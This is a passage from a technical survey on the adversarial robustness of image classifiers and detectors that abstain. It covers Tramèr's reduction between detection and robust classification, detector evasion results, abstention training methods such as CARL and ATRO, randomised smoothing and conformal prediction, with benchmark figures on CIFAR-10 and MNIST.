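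Evidential networks are not robust by themselves. A 2021 study by Kopetzki and colleagues, cited by Feng and colleagues, successfully attacked models of this type. Sournac and colleagues' network averaged only 20% accuracy over unaltered and attacked images when they trained it with the evidential loss but without the adversarial part of their method. The full method, which also penalizes changes in the evidence under attack, averaged 72%. It ranked its answers better than all six existing methods in the comparison, although some of them were slightly more accurate under attack.

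*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of evidential networks can become ineffective if the strength of the penalty on evidence for incorrect classes is poorly tuned.

AutoAttack searches for perturbations that produce wrong labels, but does not optimize them to lower the entropy. The coverage of 18% to 26% is therefore an upper bound, and an attacker who also targeted the uncertainty could reduce coverage further.

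## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Besides uncertainty, detectors can use pixel statistics or values inside the network, and some rely on a second network trained to spot attacks. Their developers often report very high detection rates. Someone judging such a claim may lack the time or skill to design a new attack for every detector.

A theorem by Tramèr offers a quicker check. It converts a claim about a detector into a claim about an ordinary robust classifier, and researchers have tested robust classifiers far more thoroughly than detectors. If the converted figure is well above what the best robust classifiers achieve, the detection claim is probably wrong.

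### Ten detectors and the attacks that beat them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one. One detector, by Metzen and colleagues, was a small network that takes the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier as input. It caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM or another simple attack. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded every time. It needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.227, compared with 0.169 without the detector, and both changes are too small to see.

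Carlini and Wagner designed that attack by merging the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". The extra class's score is the classifier's top score multiplied by (1 + the detector's output). The detector's output is positive for suspicious images. If the top score is 10 and the detector's output is 0.2, the extra class has the highest score, 12, so the detector flags the image. If the output is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and the detector doesn't flag the image. An ordinary attack on the merged network finds images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

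Tests with fixed attacks are misleading because a detector may pick up traces of one particular attack. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on MNIST because the pixels near the edge of a digit image are nearly always black, and the attack changed them. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged to avoid detection. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the detector could not distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones.

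One failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. The hardest of the ten detectors to beat measured disagreement between dropout passes, much like the dropout BNNs discussed earlier. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because the uncertainty term made the attack's loss hard to optimise. They then attacked many fixed dropout settings at once and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this required changes about five times larger than usual, but they were still invisible.

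A reader who learns that a detector withstood an adaptive attack therefore can't easily tell a good detector from a bad attack.

### Building a classifier out of a detector

Tramèr proves that anyone with a detector that is robust with abstention at distance ε can build a classifier that is strictly robust at ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works like this:

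1. Run the detector on x̂. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one on which the detector does answer, and give that answer.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Let ε be 8 pixel levels, and let x be a picture of a cat on which the detector meets its requirement. The detector outputs "cat" on x, and within 8 levels of x it either outputs "cat" or abstains. The new classifier only has to withstand changes of up to 4 levels, so the perturbed picture x̂ is at most 4 levels from x. If the detector doesn't abstain on x̂, it therefore outputs "cat".

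If the detector abstains on x̂, the search will find something, because x is within 4 levels of x̂ and the detector answers on x. The search may find a different input x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

$$d(x,x')\ \le\ d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

So x′ is within 8 levels of x, where the detector's only possible answer is "cat". The classifier is therefore right everywhere within 4 levels of x. The same holds for every other image where the detector meets its requirement. On unaltered images, the classifier is at least as accurate as the detector, because it copies all the detector's answers.

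Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver sees something like 010 or 110 and knows there is an error. But the receiver can reliably correct the message, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111, only if no more than one digit has flipped. Abstaining is like detecting an error, and searching for a nearby accepted input is like looking for the nearest valid message.

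### Building a detector out of a classifier

The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is strictly robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector answers only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of the one it receives, and otherwise abstains.

If the classifier is robust within ε/2 of an unaltered cat picture x, it labels every image in that range "cat", and the detector answers "cat" on x. If an attacker could find an image x̂ within ε of x on which the detector answers "dog", the classifier would have to answer "dog" everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. But the midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier already answers "cat" there, so no such x̂ exists.

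This direction lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The detector gives the right answer on an unaltered image only if the classifier is robust around that image. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 becomes a detector that is right on 79% of unaltered images, even if the classifier is right on many more.

Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. If pixel values must be whole numbers and ε is 5 levels, no value is within 2.5 levels of both 100 and 105. The problem disappears if ε is even or if pixel values can be fractions.

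### Limits of the theorem

The search makes the constructed classifier useless in practice, because even a ball of 4 levels contains too many images to check. A gradient method could look for an accepted image instead, but it might miss the only one, so the guarantee would be lost.

Using the theorem as a check therefore assumes that unlimited computation wouldn't make classifiers far more robust. In 2022 Tramèr thought this assumption was likely to hold, because adversarial training could already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggested that classifiers were limited by a lack of data. Bartoldson and colleagues have since improved robustness with more computation, but they used it to train larger models on more images, whereas Tramèr's construction uses it only when the model is in use. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*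 (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) cites tests by Croce and colleagues in which none of the defences that do extra computation on each input improved on ordinary defences under adaptive attacks.

The proof also requires the distance to obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover some realistic attacks. For example, an attacker might cover part of an image with a sticker, and such attacks are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels covered. Suppose x̂ differs from x by a sticker in the top left corner, and x′ differs from x̂ by one in the bottom right. Then x′ differs from x by two separate stickers, not one sticker of twice the size, so the step of the proof that uses the triangle inequality fails.

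A limit on robust classifiers carries over to detectors if it holds however much computation is available. In the synthetic task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used earlier, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19% at ε = 0.06. A detector with the same accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy with abstention at ε = 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the distance here, but the theorem requires doubling it.) Proofs that a robust classifier is too hard to compute do not carry over, because the classifier built from a detector is also too hard to compute.

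### Converting published claims

Miller and colleagues (2019) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 75% robust accuracy with abstention at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find had 30% robust accuracy at that distance. So either the detector result implied more than double the record for robust classification, or the claim was wrong.

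Many papers report error rates instead of robust accuracy. Subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors from 100% gives a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4. The best classifier scored only 10% at a distance of 2. The detector was tested against an adaptive attack, but evidently a weak one.

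Tramèr converted the claims for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. Some of the 12 claims are less doubtful than others because the gap is small. One implied 7% robust accuracy where the best classifier had 5%, and another implied 43% against 36%. The classifier scores are upper bounds, so the true gaps may be wider. Tramèr chose papers whose results were easy to convert, so the 14 are not a random sample.

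Classifiers have improved since 2022, so this check needs current scores. The last column of the table uses the RobustBench records given earlier. The leaderboards don't cover these exact distances, but a model's robust accuracy can't be higher in a larger ball than in a smaller one. No listed CIFAR-10 model exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, so none can exceed it at 10/255.

| Data set | Detector's claim | Implied for a classifier | Classifier score in 2022 | Most that any listed model can reach now |
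|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% at ℓ2 1.7 | 90% at ℓ2 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% at ℓ2 2.9 | 75% at ℓ2 1.45 | 30% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 76% at 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% |

Three of the four claims would still imply a record today. The remaining claim, by Miller and colleagues, can't be checked against the leaderboard, because its ℓ2 scores are for a distance of only 0.5. A tester would have to attack a current model at a distance of 1.45 to find out.

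A claim that passes the check can still be false. Roth and colleagues (2019) claimed 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 66% at 4/255, where the best classifier already had 79%. The claim is plausible, but it needs a proper adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on their own detector, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and reported 57.1% at 8/255, which is also well below 79%.

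### Certified detectors

A weak attack can't inflate certified robustness, so certified models are a cleaner test of whether detection can handle perturbations twice as large as classification can. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, trained a classifier with an added abstain class. For each wrong class, the certificate must show that either the correct class or the abstain class scores at least as high at every point of the perturbation ball.

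They used interval bound propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. If one input lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the final scores. The limits get looser with every layer, so the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

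On CIFAR-10, the detector had a certified robust accuracy with abstention of 36.4% at a distance of 8/255. Tramèr gives this figure as 37% and compares it with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which reached 39% at 4/255. When the distances were doubled, the detector reached 32% at 16/255 and the classifier 33% at 8/255. The detector therefore did about as well as the classifier did at half the distance, as the theorem would suggest.

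The same figures suggest that abstention may add little at a fixed distance. At 8/255, the classifier scored 33% and the detector about 36%. The detector was right on only 44.4% of unaltered images, far too few for most uses.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, later used several abstain classes and improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5%. This gain doesn't conflict with the theorem, because even a certified detector with 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply only a classifier with 45% robust accuracy at 4/255, where adversarially trained classifiers score 79% under attack.

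### Extensions of the reduction

Tramèr's result assumes that the model is fixed before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead let the learner see the altered test images, without labels, before it chooses a model. They then apply Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, with a radius of ε/3. If a perfectly robust classifier exists at distance 2r, seeing the test images gives protection up to distance r without abstention and up to 3r with it.

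The theory has a gap because the learner doesn't know what the images looked like before the attack and may not find a suitable model. A practical version scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier scored 66.6%. The current record is 75.28%, by a classifier that never abstains.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove a different equivalence, which needs neither a norm ball nor an infeasible search. They compare a defender who can only flag inputs that fool a published model with one who can also supply a corrected label. For classification, either kind of defender can be turned into the other. If a corrected label differs from the model's, one of the two must be wrong, so the defender can flag the input. This argument fails for generative models because one input can have many good answers. Even for classification, the defender who corrects labels may still flag an input instead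 of answering, so the result doesn't provide an efficient way to turn a detector into a strictly robust classifier.

### What abstention is worth inside a norm ball

How much accuracy is gained by doubling the distance depends on how quickly robust accuracy falls as the ball grows. Around 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers had robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255 and 67% at 8/255. Tramèr's method would turn the classifier that scored 79% at 4/255 into a detector that has 79% robust accuracy with abstention at 8/255. Abstention would then add about 12 points, if anyone could carry out the search.

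The gain is smaller under Chen and colleagues' requirement, which allows abstention only beyond a distance of αε. For two classes, they prove that a detector can meet this requirement wherever a classifier is strictly robust at a distance of

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

if the detector abstains on a band of the best width around the classifier's boundary. In the worst case, no detector can do better. With ε at 8/255, the classifier has to be robust at 4/255 if α is 0, at 6/255 if α is 0.5, and at the full 8/255 if α is 1. Whoever sets α is therefore also deciding how much abstention can help.

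An ideal model would hardly need abstention at these distances. The gap between CIFAR-10 classes allows strict robustness up to nearly 27 levels and robustness with abstention up to nearly 54, the point at which an attacker could turn one real image into another. Both limits are far above 8 levels. At 8/255, abstention can make up for the weakness of present classifiers and avoid forcing an answer on altered images that people can't label either.

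Someone who requires robustness with abstention at 8/255 should therefore expect scores no higher than the best classifiers reach at 4/255, and should first ask for the attack used in the evaluation if a developer reports a higher score.

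## Training a classifier to abstain on perturbed inputs

A developer can also train the classifier itself to abstain, so that it answers ordinary images and abstains on altered ones it would get wrong. Most methods add this to adversarial training. When researchers leave the attacked images out of training, nearly every attack succeeds. The main exceptions are methods with mathematical guarantees, which train on random noise instead but cover much smaller changes.

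Abstaining brings a moderate gain. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best method reached 57% robust accuracy with abstention, while an adversarially trained model that abstained when its confidence was low reached 50%.

### Abstaining near the decision boundary

The simplest method needs no new training. Laidlaw and Feizi take an adversarially trained classifier and make it abstain on any image within a distance γ of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Computing that distance exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the system runs PGD on each incoming image and abstains if PGD finds a label change within γ.

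The effect depends on the signed margin of each unaltered image. This is its distance to the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the image wrong. If F(t) is the share of images with a margin below t, then

$$\text{natural error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$$

The model answers correctly only when the margin is above γ, which gives the first formula. The second formula holds because an attacker can lower the margin by at most ε and must bring it below −γ to get a wrong answer accepted, so only images whose margin starts below ε−γ are at risk.

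| γ on CIFAR-10 | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Adversarial error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

When γ is half of ε, this is Tramèr's method for building a detector from a classifier, except that it uses PGD instead of an exhaustive search. By Tramèr's proof, if the model answers an image correctly, an attacker can't perturb that image to make the model give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. At γ = 4/255, robust accuracy is therefore 62.9% with abstention, compared with 49.1% for the same classifier without it.

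To get this result, the classifier must abstain on 30% of ordinary images and run an attack on every input. The 62.9% figure is also correct only if PGD finds every nearby change of label, and PGD seems to miss a few. The natural error at γ = 8/255 and the adversarial error at γ = 0 both estimate F(8/255), but the first, which uses the run-time check, is 50.3%, and the second, which uses the full attack, is 50.9%.

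### The trade-off for a fixed boundary

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable for two classes if the decision boundary stays fixed. Enlarging the region where the model abstains always raises the natural error, because the model now abstains on some unaltered inputs it used to classify correctly, and those abstentions count as errors. It also always lowers the adversarial error, because the model now abstains on some attacked inputs it used to misclassify, and abstaining on attacked inputs does not count as an error.

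Their one-dimensional example has two equally common classes. Class 0 produces numbers x with density 1.5e^(−1.5x), and class 1 produces them with density 0.5e^(−0.5x), so class 0 tends to give smaller numbers. The two densities are equal at ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the best place for the boundary. The attacker changes the rates from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.7, making the classes harder to tell apart. If the model abstains between a and b, the errors are

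$$\text{natural}=\tfrac12 e^{-1.5a}+\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-0.5b}\big),\qquad \text{adversarial}=\tfrac12 e^{-1.2b}+\tfrac12\big(1-e^{-0.7a}\big)$$

| Model abstains between | Natural error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (a = b = 1.10) | 31% | 40% |
| 0.6 and 1.6 | 48% | 24% |
| 1.10 and 2.89 | 48% | 28% |

The natural error includes abstentions. When the model abstains between 0.6 and 1.6, it gives wrong answers on 17% of ordinary inputs, down from 31%, and abstains on 30%.

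The last two rows have the same natural error, so where the model abstains matters as well as how often. Al Makdah and colleagues show that when the abstention interval is best placed, extending it slightly at either end must remove the same amount of adversarial error per point of natural error added. Lowering the bottom end from 0.6 removes 0.75 points, and raising the top end from 1.6 removes 0.78. These rates are nearly equal, so the interval is close to the best one for this natural error.

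The theorem does not cover a model whose decision boundary can change, so training the boundary and the abstentions together might lower both errors.

### Learning when to abstain

Laidlaw and Feizi tried this with Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which gives the network an extra "abstain" class. The loss on an attacked image is low if either the correct class or the abstain class is probable. One version is

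$$\ell=-\log\big(p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

If an attacked image gets probabilities of 0.10 for the correct class and 0.85 for abstaining, the loss is 0.05, compared with 2.30 in ordinary adversarial training. The trainer adds λ times this loss to the usual loss on unaltered images, so a larger λ leads to more abstention. Another term penalises steep gradients.

Attacks for training were difficult to find because raising this loss directly often failed, as the gradients were uninformative. The researchers instead raised the score of the best wrong class relative to the higher of the correct and abstain scores. They also shrank the steps during the attack, because large steps could jump over a narrow gap between the regions where the network answered correctly and where it abstained. A network trained against one version of the attack was often weak against another, so the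 researchers switched between versions at random during training.

With λ = 1, CARL classified 68.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, abstained on 30.0% and misclassified 1.8%. Its adversarial error at 8/255 was 35.8% under six attacks combined. The strongest single attack produced an error of 30.1%, so testing with only one attack would have underestimated the model's error.

CARL's advantage over the boundary method was small on CIFAR-10. One version of CARL had a natural error of 35.6% and an adversarial error of 28.2%, compared with 37.1% and 29.2% for the boundary method at γ = 4/255. The boundary method was tested against only one kind of attack, so the true difference may be larger. On MNIST, CARL cut the adversarial error by more than half at the same natural error.

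CARL does not penalize abstaining when the input is attacked. *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) applies a fixed penalty c. It trains a classifier together with a separate function that decides whether to answer. The attacker picks the point in the ball with the highest loss, which is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a right answer. For linear models, an exact formula gives the attacker's best choice. For neural networks, training needs an approximate attack such as PGD.

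The penalty for abstaining, c, must be below 0.5, which creates a problem on hard data. A model that abstains on every input has a worst-case loss of exactly c. A classifier that never abstains and fails on half the images under attack has a loss of 0.5, which is worse for every permitted value of c. ATRO can produce a useful model only if training finds one with a worst-case loss below c.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later found that ATRO performed poorly on CIFAR-10. They set each method's threshold to keep at least 95% of its correct answers. Under PGD at 8/255, 36.0% of ATRO's accepted answers were correct, compared with 51.7% for CARL and 57.3% for an adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold. The attack targeted only the classifier, so all three figures are probably too high.

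### Lowering confidence as the change grows

Another weakness of adversarial training is that it teaches the network to be confident all the way to the edge of the ball, and adversarial examples often lie just outside. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the network to become less confident as the change δ grows. They hoped it would stay unsure beyond the ball, so that an abstention threshold would also reject inputs with larger changes.

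For K classes, the probability that the network should learn to give the correct class is

$$p=\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

The training target assigns probability p to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes, p is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 for a change of 10% of ε, and 0.10 for a change of half of ε, which is no better than guessing. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images, and the other half consists of images altered to make the network as confident as possible in a wrong class.

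This explains why the method abstains so readily. On SVHN, its threshold was about 0.6, and p falls below that once the change exceeds about 6% of ε. If the threshold on MNIST is similar, a network trained at ε = 0.3 should abstain after a change of about 0.017. That fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that this MNIST defence abstains after tiny changes.

Stutz and colleagues tested this method with seven kinds of attack, including some that maximised confidence in the wrong class. Chen and colleagues later used stronger attacks. The table gives the failure rates from both papers for this method and for adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

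| Data and ε | Adversarial training, first test | Calibrated method, first test | Adversarial training, later test | Calibrated method, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% | 100% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, about 8/255 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, about 16/255 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 62.7% | 68.4% | 50.0% | 72.3% |
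| CIFAR-10, about 16/255 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 91.2% |

The first test measures errors among accepted images, while the later one also counts abstentions on unaltered images as failures and uses a different threshold on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Even so, the advantage at larger ε disappeared on SVHN and was never present on CIFAR-10. It remained on MNIST, where abstaining is often right at ε = 0.4 because some altered digits look like other digits.

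The method did keep accuracy high on unaltered images. Its error on CIFAR-10 before any abstention was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training. In the first test, it also handled other kinds of change better than adversarial training did. For CIFAR-10 images altered by an ℓ2 distance of 2, its failure rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training. It is unclear whether this advantage would hold against stronger attacks, because the published results of the later test cover only ℓ∞ changes.

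### Coupling two confidence scores

Pang and colleagues start from true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This score would make abstention easy if anyone could compute it. Suppose the network's top probability is above 0.5. If the answer is right, the true confidence equals that probability, so it is also above 0.5. If the answer is wrong, the correct class has at most the remaining probability, which is below 0.5. Abstaining unless both scores are above 0.5 would therefore catch every error.

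True confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so it can't be computed in use, when that label is unknown. A small added network therefore learns to predict the ratio of true confidence to top probability. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and the correct label, "dog", 0.2, the predicted ratio should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Multiplying the predicted ratio by the top probability gives the "rectified" confidence, which should be about 0.2 here. The added network shares most of its layers with the classifier, so it needs little extra computation. Both train on attacked images.

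The separation provably holds under small errors in the ratio. If the learned ratio is within 0.05 of the true one, the top probability must be above 0.526 instead of 0.5. For a right answer with a top probability of 0.55, the learned ratio is at least 0.95, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.52. For a wrong answer with the same top probability, the true ratio is at most 0.82, so the learned ratio is at most 0.87 and the rectified confidence is at most 0.48.

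The theorem assumes that the ratio is accurate on attacked images, but an attacker will try to make it inaccurate. No one can check the ratio's accuracy in deployment without the true label. In practice, the learned score was far from the ideal one. For an adversarially trained network under PGD at 8/255, thresholding on true confidence raised accuracy from 53.6% to 88.8%. In a separate test with a longer attack, accuracy was 58.2% with rectified confidence and 57.3% with plain confidence.

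The paper's result under AutoAttack, where abstention raised accuracy from 48.6% to 84.3%, looks better than it should. AutoAttack returns an altered image only when it has caused an error, and otherwise returns the original. The score therefore only has to separate altered images from originals, which is much easier than picking out the errors when every image is altered.

In the other test, an attacker needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.28 to defeat both the classifier and the rectified score, compared with 0.87 for the classifier alone. An attack counted as successful only if the score rose above the median for the training set. A threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers would normally be much lower, so an attacker could get past it with a smaller change.

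### Charging more for small changes

Chen and colleagues make the cost of abstaining depend on how much the attacker has changed the image. In one version, abstaining after a change of size r costs

$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^t$$

With t = 2, the loss for abstaining on an unaltered image is 1, the same as for a wrong answer. The loss falls to 0.25 at half of ε and to 0 at the edge of the ball. Developers often won't know in advance what loss to assign to abstention, so the researchers recommend measuring robust accuracy for a range of sizes of the inner ball, where abstention counts as failure. They prove that the resulting curve is enough to calculate the total loss whenever the loss for abstaining falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the change grows.

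Their own method closely resembles Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary method but uses a much smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, the system takes 10 PGD steps within 0.0055 of the image, or about 1.4 pixel levels, and abstains if the label changes. They chose that radius so that the system abstains on about 5% of the unaltered images it would otherwise get right.

An attacker who wants an accepted error must find an image that gets the same wrong label before and after the check. The check is a PGD run with no simple gradient, so the researchers designed attacks that use an approximate one. They also tested every other method with attacks suited to it. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy with abstention on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the middle column, abstaining after a change of up to 10% of ε also counts as a failure.

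| Method | 8/255 | 8/255, no abstention on small changes | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Extra abstain class (Sheikholeslami and colleagues) | 46.7% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| Coupled confidence scores | 48.8% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
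| Adversarial training, small-radius check | 56.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, small-radius check | 57.1% | 57.1% | 21.9% |

With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the coupled scores did no better than a plain confidence threshold and perhaps no worse. The small-radius check did clearly better, but it is not a certificate, since 10 steps of PGD can miss a nearby change of label. Under AutoAttack alone, the TRADES version would have scored 61.5%, over four points higher than under the tailored attacks.

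The check adds 10 forward and backward passes to every prediction. It can also be the wrong choice when the model could have classified the altered images correctly. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 with t = 2, the check with TRADES had an average loss of 0.130, compared with 0.075 for a confidence threshold, because it abstained on many heavily altered images that the other model classified correctly.

Every score in the table is below the strict-robustness record of 75.28%, so a better base classifier can matter more than the abstention rule. The small-radius check works with any base classifier, so a developer could add it to a stronger one.

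### Results from 2026

Recent work has improved the underlying classifier more than its abstentions. Without abstaining, the evidential network of Sournac and colleagues correctly classified 88.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 55.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Two of the six existing methods they tested were up to 0.8 points more accurate under attack but about 3 points less accurate on unaltered images.

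The training attack searches for the altered image that most changes the network's evidence, and training penalises that change. The penalty measures the change in the logarithm of 1 plus each class's evidence. If none of these logarithms changes by more than 0.1, a class probability of 0.50 must stay between 0.41 and 0.61. The penalty seems to matter more than the choice of attack. Aiming the training attack at the label instead ranked right and wrong answers slightly better.

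Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system accepts an answer if the verifier also gives that class a high enough probability. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images altered to fool both networks. In some of that training, the images are also altered so that the classifier's internal representations of them resemble those of the target class.

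On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept its accuracy of 93.0%, and the verifier rejected 5.5% of unaltered images. The system accepted 57% of successful attacks at 8/255 when the attacker targeted both networks. That suggests a robust accuracy with abstention of roughly 40%, and an attacker who tried every wrong class would probably lower it. Without the resemblance term, the system accepted 51%, so a simpler version was safer. It accepted 96% of attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3, which the verifier had not been trained on.

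### Leaving out adversarial training

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained the verifier without the attacked images, and the share of attacks it accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Four other detectors not trained on attacked images, including simple confidence thresholds, accepted between 98% and 100% of attacks that targeted their own scores.

Pang and colleagues found much the same for an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold. PGD cut its accuracy to 0.22%, and abstaining on the least confident answers changed this to 0.18%. The threshold didn't help because the network was at least as confident in its errors as in its few correct answers.

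The verifier is the most direct evidence that abstention depends closely on robustness. It learns to recover the true label of attacked images, so it is itself an adversarially trained classifier, with 85.7% accuracy on unaltered images. The system uses it to reject another network's answers, which preserves that network's higher accuracy, but the system can reject an attack only when the verifier is robust to it.

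### Guarantees from a noisy vote

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without adversarial training. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. A small change to the image can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the original and the altered image overlap heavily. The base classifier normally trains on noisy images so that it can recognise them.

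Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact version of this in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the top class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies with p above 0.5, then the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function. A real system sees only a sample of copies, so it uses a lower confidence limit for p and abstains if that limit is not above 0.5. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies vote "cat". The lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and with σ at 0.25 the certified distance is about 0.28. If only 530 copies vote "cat", the lower limit is about 0.48 and the system abstains.

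These abstentions occur when the vote is too close to call, with or without an attack. An attacker can cause one by moving the image towards the edge of the certified region, which can narrow the margin of the vote. But within that region, the sampled vote gives a wrong answer only with the small probability that the confidence limit allows.

The guarantee is hard to extend to the usual ℓ∞ ball. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a distance of only about 0.95. With σ at 1, a 96% vote would be enough, but that much noise hides most of the picture.

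### Sets of labels instead of one answer

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The developer gives each label a score, such as 1 minus its probability, and finds a threshold that is above the scores of 90% of the true labels in a separate calibration set. For a new image, the system returns every label that scores below the threshold. With a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the returned set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, as long as new images come from the same source as the calibration set.

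An attack breaks that last condition, and Sournac and colleagues note that it can make conformal methods unreliable. The remedy is to raise the threshold by the largest amount an attacker could add to the true label's score. In 2022, Gendler and colleagues published a way to do this using the same noise as randomised smoothing. They average the score over noisy copies of the image and apply Φ⁻¹ to the average. An attacker who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance δ can then change the result by at most δ/σ.

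Suppose the original threshold on the average score is 0.70, so the set includes every label with an average probability of at least 0.30. For δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the threshold rises from Φ⁻¹(0.70), which is 0.52, to 1.02. This corresponds to an average score of 0.85, so the set now includes every label above about 0.15. For an image with average probabilities of 0.50, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.05, the set grows from one label to three. A strict guarantee must also allow for error in estimating the averages from a sample.

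A system could answer when the set has one label and abstain otherwise, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. If 40% of images get a single label, and all the failures fall among them, then 10 of every 40 answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over images, so an attacker who can choose the images may pick ones on which it fails.

### Certified training for Bayesian networks

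Wicker and colleagues (2021) also proposed a way to train BNNs with certificates. The errors in their attack code, described earlier, don't affect these certificates. Their method replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a mix of the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image and a lower bound on that probability anywhere in the ball. Interval bound propagation supplies the lower bound.

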